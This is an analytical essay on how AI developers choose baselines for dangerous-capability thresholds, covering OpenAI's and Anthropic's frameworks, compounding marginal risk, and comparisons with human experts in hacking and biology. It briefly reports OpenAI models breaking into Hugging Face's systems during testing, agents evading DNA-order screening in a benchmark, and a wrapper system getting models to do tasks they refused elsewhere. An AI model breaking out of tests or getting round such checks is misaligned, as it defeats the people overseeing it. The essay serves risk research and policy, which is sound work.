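Other companies have written this reasoning into their policies. Microsoft's framework includes a model's uplift over "currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that graded such documents. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework reserves its strictest response for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it describes. Taken literally, this condition is very hard to meet.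 A model that made an attack five times cheaper would not meet it if attackers could already carry out the attack at the higher price, and a model that opened a completely new route would stop meeting it as soon as a rival model matched it.

OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria for which dangers to track. It treats an outcome as new if existing tools could not produce it at the same scale, for the same people or at the same price, so a fivefold fall in cost can make an outcome new.

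OpenAI's framework makes room for today's alternatives at a later stage. Once a model has crossed a threshold, an internal committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group considers whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. Its evidence includes the risk that already exists because other developers have released models of similar ability, and what those developers have done to protect them. A separate clause deals with a rival that releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. (Critical is the level above High.) OpenAI argues that such a release could raise the risk for everyone and limit what its own safeguards can achieve. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that field, provided it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and meets three conditions:

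- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it says publicly that it is making the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to show this.

A model can thus be dangerous by the standard of 2021 and still be released with weaker safeguards because another developer has released a similar one. The two parts of the document are consistent, since the fixed date decides whether a model needs safeguards and the state of the market can affect how strong they must be. But a firm threshold does less good if the safeguards it triggers can be relaxed, so it matters how much the conditions for relaxing them would prevent.

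The last condition is weak in the case that matters most, when the rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguard is then more protective. Publicity helps outsiders object to the change but doesn't limit it. That leaves OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk, which again depends on the choice of baseline. A second dangerous model might add considerable danger compared with the world before the rival's release, but once the rival's model is out, a near-copy adds almost nothing, and the condition on overall risk is easy to meet.

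*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had already identified this gap. It generally prefers thresholds based on how much AI increases risk, but finds it unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company may count its own. It also considers a baseline that includes models rivals are expected to release. Each company could then behave recklessly because it assumed the others would. OpenAI's clause avoids this last problem, at least as written, because it applies only after a rival has released something.

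### How far open models trail

For someone who wants to do harm, the best alternative to a closed model will often be an open-weight one. The user can retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer can't take it back. So the value of a closed model's safeguards depends largely on how far open models lag behind it.

Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous level of skill, and open models take a year to catch up. Safeguards on the closed model then keep that skill from most wrongdoers for about a year, which gives defenders time to fix software, screen DNA orders or train staff. If the lag is three months, defenders have only that long. A short lag makes it harder to justify an expensive safeguard on a closed model, and easier to justify spending on defences that work whichever model the attacker uses. It also makes releasing an open model that moves the frontier much more serious,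 because the release ends the delay for everyone at once.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* bases the safeguards for an open release on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them calls for the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. One that matches them calls for standard tests and shared safety guidance. One well below them needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance by industry and the community.

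This makes sense as a way to allocate scarce evaluators, but the categories move with the frontier. A model "well below the frontier" this year may be more capable than every model that existed when companies first wrote their thresholds, yet it would still get the lightest treatment. How far open models lag can also differ by field, so a general score for coding, mathematics and reasoning may be a poor guide to whether an open model is months or years behind at planning laboratory work.

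A fair post-AI baseline has to consist of the help that a wrongdoer can actually obtain, after refusals, account bans and monitoring. Suppose an open model and a closed one are equally skilled, but the closed one refuses nearly all dangerous requests. Comparing their skill alone would wrongly suggest that the open model adds nothing, although it gives an attacker abilities that the closed model almost entirely withholds. A developer therefore has to test a rival's safeguards as well as its abilities, and few companies can do that thoroughly to a competitor.

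### Small steps

The most serious problem with a moving baseline is that small increases add up. Suppose a rule bars any release that raises the success rate of would-be attackers by more than 5 percentage points over the best tool already available. If 10% of attackers succeed at the start, and five companies in turn release models that each add 3 points to the one before, every release complies with the rule, but 25% of attackers succeed by the end.

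| | Success rate | Added to the best tool so far | Added to the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | – | – |
| First release | 13% | +3 | +3 |
| Second release | 16% | +3 | +6 |
| Third release | 19% | +3 | +9 |
| Fourth release | 22% | +3 | +12 |
| Fifth release | 25% | +3 | +15 |

No release breaks the rule, yet the total has risen by 15 points, or 150 more successes in every thousand attempts. If the baseline had stayed fixed at the starting point, the second release would have crossed the limit. In general, if the limit is L points and there are n releases, the total can rise by as much as n × L without anyone breaking the rule. More frequent releases weaken the rule further, because a company can split a 15-point jump into several updates that each fall within the limit. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, since companies have commercial reasons to release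 often.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a possible "boiling frog" dynamic and compares it with the GAMAB principle from European transport. GAMAB, short for a French phrase meaning "globally at least as good", requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. GAMAB also takes what exists today as its baseline, but risk does not accumulate under it, because that would require both a moving baseline and permission for each new system to add a little risk.

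Defenders of the post-AI baseline correctly argue that if the fifth company cancels its release, it prevents only 3 points of added risk, and only until somebody else builds a similar model. Holding it responsible for all 15 would mean blaming it for what four other companies did. But the other four can say the same about their own 3 points, and if all five act on this argument, the risk still rises by 15 points. A limit on the total can prevent this, but no single company can enforce one, so it takes an agreement between companies or a regulator.

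The total increase may also be smaller than the sum of the increases from each release. The table assumes that defenses don't improve between releases. If defenders patch software or improve screening, the fifth model might leave attackers with an 18% chance of success instead of the 25% in the table. A comparison with a fixed baseline has to account for these improvements too, which means estimating the actual danger after each release and not just adding up the test scores.

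Harm from accidents adds up more reliably than some other kinds of harm. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, points out that when one company lowers its protections to match another's, total risk stays the same only under certain conditions, which accidents don't meet. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, whatever a rival's chatbot does. The paper also warns that one company lowering its protections could lead many others to do so at the same time, so safety standards might collapse quickly as well as erode slowly.

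*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects on similar grounds to Microsoft's wording, which makes the company's risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies accept. The review gave Microsoft 10% on whether it had used risk modelling to show that its thresholds and safeguards keep risk within its stated tolerance.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, puts the objection more bluntly and calls marginal risk another excuse to keep building dangerous systems. Its example is a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses so carelessly that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The complaint is right in this case. If ten such laboratories act independently, the chance that at least one starts a pandemic is about 9.6% a month, and an eleventh raises it to about 10.5%. The eleventh adds nearly its full 1%, so the carelessness of the others excuses almost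 none of it.

An attacker who already has ten equally helpful chatbots gains very little from an eleventh. The argument that other systems already offer the same help therefore has some force when the concern is deliberate misuse, but very little when the concern is that the system itself will go wrong, because each additional system is another one that could.

### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI kept its 2021 baseline in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with California's and the European Union's new requirements for advanced models. The framework repeats the 2021 wording for the middle of three tiers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The lowest tier gives no date and covers models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", or only minor help to experts.

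As search engines absorb AI, these two descriptions will begin to overlap. A strong model could fit the lowest tier because it offers little advantage over a 2026 search engine, and also fit the middle tier because it offers a large advantage over the tools of 2021. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by using the same year in both descriptions.

OpenAI may get the chance to address this question. In July 2026, during testing, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The following month, OpenAI found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Axios described this in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* as a rewrite of a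 document that mostly dates back to 2023, although OpenAI had revised its thresholds in April 2025. OpenAI intends to involve outside organisations, but it is less clear who inside the company will do the work. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

No replacement for the existing framework seems to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI was still using it on 1 September, when it confirmed that Astra was Critical. At the end of that month OpenAI was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe enough to continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before it moves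 to public use. Until a new edition changes this, 2021 remains the baseline for biology and chemistry.

The August announcement doesn't mention baselines. It is about monitoring and containing models that are still in training, where a pre-AI baseline is little use. When a model breaks out of a test environment, there is no attacker whose chances with the tools of 2021 could serve as a comparison. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* similarly notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline in the usual sense. A rewrite prompted by such an incident could easily leave the 2021 clause unchanged, or drop it without anyone having argued that a different comparison would be better.

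## The case for comparing agents with human labour

A search engine, a free hacking toolkit and a chatbot that only answers questions all leave the user to do the work. Would-be attackers who can't do it can try to find someone who can. A burglar who can't pick locks, for example, can look for a crooked locksmith. Once an AI agent can open the lock, the argument goes, it should be compared with the locksmith on success rate, price, speed and availability.

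Researchers who test agents have begun to compare them with human labour. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) write in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* that earlier contests between agents and human hackers missed the most critical marginal risk, the "unprecedented speed and efficiency gains" from running many capable agents at once. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents in biology, lists human baselines among its principles for a good test, because evaluators need them to judge how far a new model goes beyond the status quo. Both groups agree with the sceptics that AI should be compared with the world without it, but they include skilled people in that world.

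### Three numbers

The comparison needs three numbers: the success rate, the cost per success, and the hours of skilled time saved. If a share s of attempts succeed and each attempt costs c, a success costs on average

c / s.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of attempts at $20 each, and a specialist succeeds in 60% of attempts at $600 each. The specialist is six times as reliable, but each success costs $1,000 on average with the specialist and $200 with the agent.

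This formula assumes that the attacker can recognise a success and that every new attempt has the same chance as the last. The second assumption is often wrong. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks agents' ability on software tasks, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who runs the agent twenty times on a task it always fails spends $400 without a single success.

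For the hours saved, let H be the time a skilled person needs to do the task alone, and r the time they spend instructing the agent and checking its work. If the agent fails, they do the task themselves. Their expected time is then r + (1 − s)H, and the saving is

sH − r.

If a task takes a person ten hours and an agent succeeds at it half the time, using the agent saves the person four hours on average if checking its work takes one hour, and loses them an hour if checking takes six.

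An attacker with no skills can't fall back on doing the task alone, so the important number for them is r, and in particular whether any of it calls for expertise. An agent that saves a professional nine hours out of ten may be useless to a novice who can't do the remaining hour's work. How easy it is to check the result also matters. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, while someone in a laboratory may need further tests to know whether they have made the right thing.

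### Against professional penetration testers

Lin and colleagues ran their comparison on the live computer science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines. Ten professional penetration testers each received a flat $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The researchers gave the same job to six existing agents and to two versions of ARTEMIS, a system they had built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model hands out work to other models, and a separate module checks what they report. One version ran on GPT-5 alone and the other on a mixture of models from three companies. Participants earned points for each flaw they found, with more for technically difficult or severe flaws. The researchers counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work.

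The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second of the fifteen ranked participants, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The GPT-5 version came seventh. Three of the existing agents came eleventh, fourteenth and last. The other three found nothing, two of them because they refused the task.

| | Rank | Score | Valid findings | Cost of ten hours | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 111.4 | 13 | $600 | $46 |
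| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 95.2 | 9 | $590 | $66 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7 | 53.2 | 6 | $182 | $30 |
| Average of the ten professionals | – | 61.2 | 6.9 | $600 | $87 |

The last two columns are estimates. They assume that ARTEMIS's costs built up evenly over the sixteen hours for which Lin and colleagues report them, and that a professional costs $60 an hour, which the researchers based on average American salaries. At the $2,000 that the professionals actually received, their cost per finding would be more than three times as high.

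The abstract reports that ARTEMIS came second and that some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Both statements are correct, but they describe different versions. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, and the $18 version came seventh. The second-placed version cost less per valid finding than the average professional but more than the best one. The $18 version cost less per valid finding than either, though its findings earned fewer points.

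The table leaves out the human labour that the agents still required. Two of the mixed version's eleven reports were wrong, as were five of the GPT-5 version's eleven, and somebody had to separate these from the correct ones. A researcher also watched the agents at all times, and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. A criminal could skip the supervision but would still have to check the reports.

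In a follow-up test, the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that humans had found and the agent had missed. It found each of them at least once. They concluded that its main difficulty was noticing where a flaw might be rather than exploiting it, so an expert who knows where to look would still be worth paying. The agent also had trouble with graphical interfaces and missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals had found. But both versions broke into an older server that the professionals had given up on.

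This evidence comes from ten people and two runs of ARTEMIS, too few for a statistical test, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. The tests were also shorter than the usual one to two weeks, and the IT staff knew about them and let through actions they would otherwise have blocked. That leniency probably helped both agents and professionals, but nobody knows which gained more. The models date from 2025, so the ranking probably understates what current agents can do.

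Lin and colleagues found ARTEMIS competitive with professionals. They then published it for anyone to use, arguing among other things that it added minimal risk beyond existing tools, because others had released similar tools and such tools were easy to build. Their own scores count against the claim of minimal added risk, since GPT-5 scored 53.2 inside ARTEMIS but 38.6 and 19.4 inside two existing systems.

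### Expert biologists and ABC-Bench

ABC-Bench covers the part of laboratory biology that people do on a computer. Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran eight leading models as agents with programming tools. The three tasks were to design pieces of DNA that fit together, write the program for a robot that handles liquids, and get a DNA order past the checks that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. Each model tried each task ten times, and software graded the results from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

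The human baseline came from biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of experience programming in Python. They had up to five hours for each task, received $200 per task, and could not use AI. In total they worked 175 hours.

| Task | Number of experts | Experts' average | Models' scores | Models' percentile among the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
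| Designing DNA pieces | 12 | 0.33 | 0.70–1.00 | 58th–92nd |
| Passing the order checks | 13 | 0.22 | 0.39–0.78 (four models) | 54th–100th |
| Programming the robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.51–1.00 | 90th–100th |

Liu and colleagues report that every model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. For the order checks, this can only be true of the four models that have a score, because the other four refused all or nearly all attempts and the researchers left refusals out of the averages. Excluding refusals is sensible for measuring what a model can do, but an attacker gets nothing from a refusal. Both open-weight models tested answered nearly everything and beat the median expert on each task.

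The experts' averages are also misleading. On the first task, the averages and percentiles imply that about seven of the twelve experts scored close to zero, four scored about 0.75, and one got full marks. An agent that scores 0.75 therefore does more than twice as well as the average expert, but only about as well as the five who managed the task at all. An attacker who could choose whom to hire would look for one of those five.

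Some of the zeros may reflect the format. The experts had to write code, which is how the agents usually work, but biologists normally design DNA with dedicated software or by hand. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the format may have held their experts back, and suspect that feedback after the first task would have raised later scores.

In the one laboratory check, an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote programs for a liquid-handling robot that joined pieces of DNA. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, photographed the robot's layout, told it where the materials were, and passed back any error messages. All three attempts worked, and sequencing confirmed the product. This shows that the code could work outside a simulator, at least for a standard procedure with a commercial kit. But three successes out of three are consistent with a true success rate as low as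 about 30%. No human expert did the same job, so the check doesn't measure the cost or the hours saved. It also didn't cover the other two tasks, or any work that a person must do by hand.

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, extends the labour argument to specialised biological software. Someone who uses such software has to know which program suits the job, prepare the inputs, write scripts and interpret the output. The Forum is concerned that an agent may do all this for them, so that more people can use abilities that already exist, even if AI adds nothing to biology itself. It also thinks agents could raise the ceiling of harm by helping experts design things they otherwise couldn't. It therefore thinks evaluators should test agents and biological software together, because testing either alone may miss what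 the combination can do.

This is a preliminary assessment by people in the field, with few measurements behind it. It claims that agents may reduce the practical burden of carrying out an attack by coordinating tasks and adapting plans. It cites RAND's 2024 exercise in support, but that exercise found no significant advantage from chatbots. The claim may still be right about today's agents.

### Hours as a unit

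METR's time horizon uses human labour as a unit for measuring AI ability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person t hours:

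p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k).

Here k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which that chance is 50%. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Labour is serial when it can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not agents, which usually finish several times faster.

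Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. At $60 an hour, that would be $720 of a professional's time. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, or about $320 to nearly $4,000. Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the specific number literally because METR's tasks could barely distinguish the strongest models any more.

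In May 2026 METR added an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its tracker and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 12-hour measurement for Opus 4.6 is therefore one of the last usable values from that set of tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks.

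The measure's human times are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a forum post by ErnestScribbler, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. If METR's professionals were systematically faster or slower than typical ones, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Their doubling time barely changed, though, so the measure is much better for tracking progress than for valuing one model's work.

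Human working time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Beyond thirty minutes, difficulty rose steadily with human time. A model therefore needs much less improvement to progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

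The unit varies even more between kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, which fits ARTEMIS's trouble with graphical interfaces. For making coffee in the real world, METR estimated a horizon of about two minutes with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A 12-hour horizon for software therefore doesn't indicate how much of a laboratory technician's day an AI system could take over.

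### Clean tasks and real ones

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs are messier, and agents do worse on them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how the company's own researchers use agents, estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. On METR's tasks, a model released eight months earlier had reached a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. But the human times in OpenAI's study are estimates, and its tasks come from one company. Its success rates are also rising fast, from 23% and 13% in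 March.

The same study shows that agents can be expensive. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, about five times what a penetration tester earns in eight hours at $60 an hour.

The gap may be smaller for some kinds of misuse than for research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many steps in a cyberattack need less judgement, because the attacker either gets into the system or doesn't. But an agent can still be wrong about its results, as when ARTEMIS reported failed logins as successful.

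METR also warns that its time horizon reflects the work of a newcomer, not an employee who knows the organisation and its software. This is a serious limitation for an employer deciding whether to automate a job, but it matters less for an attack from outside, where a hired hacker would also start without knowing the network. Longer exercises, such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, come closer to a whole operation than METR's separate tasks do.

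A hired expert can also refuse the job or report the client, so an agent that costs the same is still worth more to an attacker. Agents refuse too, but less reliably. For example, ARTEMIS carried out a task using the same models that had refused it inside two other systems.

### When one success is enough

Cost per success suits crimes that people commit over and over. A fraudster who makes ten thousand attempts can ignore each failure and care only about the average. A group planning an attack that could kill thousands needs only one success, and it may get only a few tries before its materials run out or the police arrive. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

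1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If a group can make three attempts, raising the success rate per attempt, s, from 1% to 5% raises its chance of at least one success from about 3% to about 14%. Cutting the price of each attempt by 90% doesn't change that chance unless money was what limited the group to three attempts. So for rare, high-harm tasks, the success rate is the most important number for an evaluator to know, and a saving of $40 an hour is almost irrelevant.

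The labour comparison is still useful in these cases, because the total danger also depends on how many groups can attempt an attack. If agents could replace some of the skills needed for the later stages of a biological attack, more groups could try, and the danger would grow even if each attempt was as likely to fail as before. Tests in which an agent works alone, or against experts, can't show how many more groups could try. That depends on what untrained people can get an agent to do for them, which researchers can learn only by giving agents to such people and measuring what they achieve.

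## The case for judging capability directly, without a baseline

The fourth position is that evaluators don't need a control group, whether it has a search engine, older software or a hired expert. They can give an agent to untrained people, see what those people achieve with it, and then ask how likely someone is to cause harm with it and how bad the harm would be. On this view, if the risk is high enough, the developer must act, even if a patient reader could have got part of the way in a library.

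### Attempts, success and damage

The argument is easiest to follow as a calculation. The expected harm in a year is

N × s × D,

where N is the number of attempts, s the chance that each one succeeds, and D the average damage from a success.

Suppose criminals make 500 attempts a year to shut down hospital computer systems, and each success costs $10 million. With search and other public sources, 4% of attempts succeed, so 20 successes cause $200 million of damage. A new model raises the rate to 5%, or 25 successes and $250 million. A trial might miss this rise of one percentage point, since detecting it would take about 6,700 people in each group. But if the government has decided to tolerate at most $100 million of this damage a year, the total with the model is two and a half times that limit.

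A trial also can't measure N, the number of attempted attacks, because its organisers decide how many people take part. If the model makes attacks so easy that criminals attempt 1,000 a year instead of 500, the damage reaches $500 million, but the trial's result is still one point.

A defender of baselines can point out that the total was already twice the limit before the model existed. Withholding the model would cut the damage from $250 million to $200 million and leave hospitals in almost as much danger. The government can use the total to judge how much protection hospitals need, but it needs the difference to judge how much of that protection a restriction on the model could provide. Supporters of the direct approach can reasonably reply that $50 million a year is a lot of damage to prevent, and that the developer controls its own model but not the criminals. But the $50 million figure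 itself comes from a comparison with a baseline.

Judging capability directly works much better when people can hardly succeed without the system. If their success rate is 0.1% without it and 30% with it, the uplift is 29.9 points, and an evaluator who ignores the baseline overstates it by 0.1 points. A control group would then be a waste of money. Developers set their most serious thresholds for roughly this situation.

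### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model's help with the tools of 2021, but its Critical threshold for cybersecurity makes no such comparison. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with suitable tools reaches the cybersecurity threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. The Critical threshold for biology is similar. It covers models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and models that can carry out the whole production process through connected equipment without human help.

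On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, given suitable tools, can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

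InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. A control group of novices with a search engine would have added little to this result, because they would almost certainly have found nothing.

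OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development of a model at the Critical level until the company specifies suitable safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. In August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security controls. In September it judged the safeguards good enough for release, with limits on access to the model's cyber abilities, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters*.

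A capability threshold therefore determines when a company must act, but not how much protection is enough. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this standard for High models "super vague", because the same standard would be right at any level of danger. A baseline can also return at this stage, since OpenAI's safety committee may consider what rivals have already released.

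OpenAI has since proposed a rule that depends even less on what an attacker could do otherwise. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), on 30 November the company called for industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient, starting with their ability to monitor a model's behaviour reliably. OpenAI suggested defining the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to compare between companies, but two models with the same perplexity could differ a great deal in how useful they are to a criminal.

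### When a company cannot rule it out

In May 2025, Anthropic had already turned on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections, for its new model Claude Opus 4 without having shown that the model helped people develop weapons. According to the Brazilian news site Último Segundo, the company said it could no longer confidently rule out that AI might help people with a basic scientific education to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

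Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force at the time, ordinary safeguards were enough only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The developer therefore had to show that the model was safe enough, even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

The two rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same data. Suppose a trial finds that a model raises novices' success rate by 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to +12, and the company considers a rise of 8 points dangerous. Under a significance test, the company reports no significant uplift because the interval includes zero. If it must rule out danger, it turns on the safeguards because the interval also includes 8. Relying on significance tests also gives companies a reason to run small, cheap trials, which can produce a reassuring result, whereas ruling out danger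 requires a large trial.

One drawback of the stricter rule is that confidence gets harder to reach as models improve. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote about a separate threshold, for AI research, that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. The company still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. If companies can never rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold stops separating dangerous models from safe ones, and every new model gets the strongest safeguards.

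The May 2025 decision also involved a baseline. Anthropic's decision rule didn't mention search, but a comparison with search helped create the doubt that triggered the rule. In one test that Último Segundo describes, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. One group had only the internet, and the other could use Claude without its usual protections. The people with Claude, especially Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer serious errors.

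### What Anthropic's thresholds now compare

Anthropic's current policy divides chemical and biological weapons into known ones (CB-1) and new ones (CB-2). According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of these definitions, a model crosses the CB-1 threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage.

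The wording mentions no search engine, textbook or year. But the word "help" implies a comparison with how a person would have done alone, and it leaves the evaluator to choose the baseline. The assessment of Claude Mythos Preview also relies on a comparison. Anthropic judged that the model had probably crossed CB-1, partly because its information saves even experts substantial time, and estimating that saving requires knowing how long the work takes without the model.

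Anthropic changed its definition for new weapons in version 3.3 of the policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording covered assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To meet the new definition, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout a new weapon's development. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it changes the question from how much better a team does with the model to whether the model can do a specialist's job. The new definition is therefore another labour comparison, with the world's best experts as the baseline.

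| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Comparison in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | Attack well-protected systems without human help | None named, though one route requires "novel" strategies |
| OpenAI, Critical biology | Enable an expert to develop a new threat, or carry out production by itself | "Novel" and "regulated" threats |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic training | Implied by "help", but not specified |
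| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace world-leading specialists | The specialists |

The wording of a capability threshold can affect which protections a company applies. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic applied protections equivalent to ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic training, but judged that it did not cross CB-2. A company that asked only whether the model could replace the best specialists would not have applied them.

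### Limits on risk

Abilities are only a stand-in for harm, so some researchers prefer to limit the harm itself. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung make the fullest case for this. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a rule that the chance of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries already have them. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. In Britain, a nuclear plant may not expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000, and the regulator considers a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable.

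A risk threshold puts different dangers on the same scale, so a company can check whether its limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons are equally strict. The threshold also has to be set in advance, which makes it harder for a company to finish a product and then decide that whatever risk the product poses is acceptable.

But someone then has to estimate the risk, which Koessler and colleagues regard as the strongest argument against the idea. There are few past incidents to learn from, governments know more about attackers while companies know more about their models, and a company whose release depends on a low estimate has a reason to produce one. Asking different experts about each stage of an attack would partly help, because no single expert would determine the result. Given these problems, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds,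 and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions.

This doesn't justify looking at capability alone. Koessler and colleagues complain that companies ask whether an ability could cause large-scale harm but mostly neglect how likely that harm is. The companies' thresholds may then be too strict, because wrongdoers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences. In the formula, a capability threshold mostly reflects s and gives little information about N.

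They also keep the baseline. They would attribute a harm to a model only if the harm would not have happened without it, which lawyers call the "but-for" test. Where AI worsens an existing danger, they would usually limit the increase. They would measure that increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks kills far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They would limit the total risk only where AI creates a new danger.

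*Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tentatively suggests that a company set the yearly risk threshold for its second-highest protections at a hundredth of the threshold for its highest. A company that chose 0.01% a year for the higher level would use 0.0001% for the lower one, in both cases before counting the effect of its safeguards. No existing test could tell these two risks apart.

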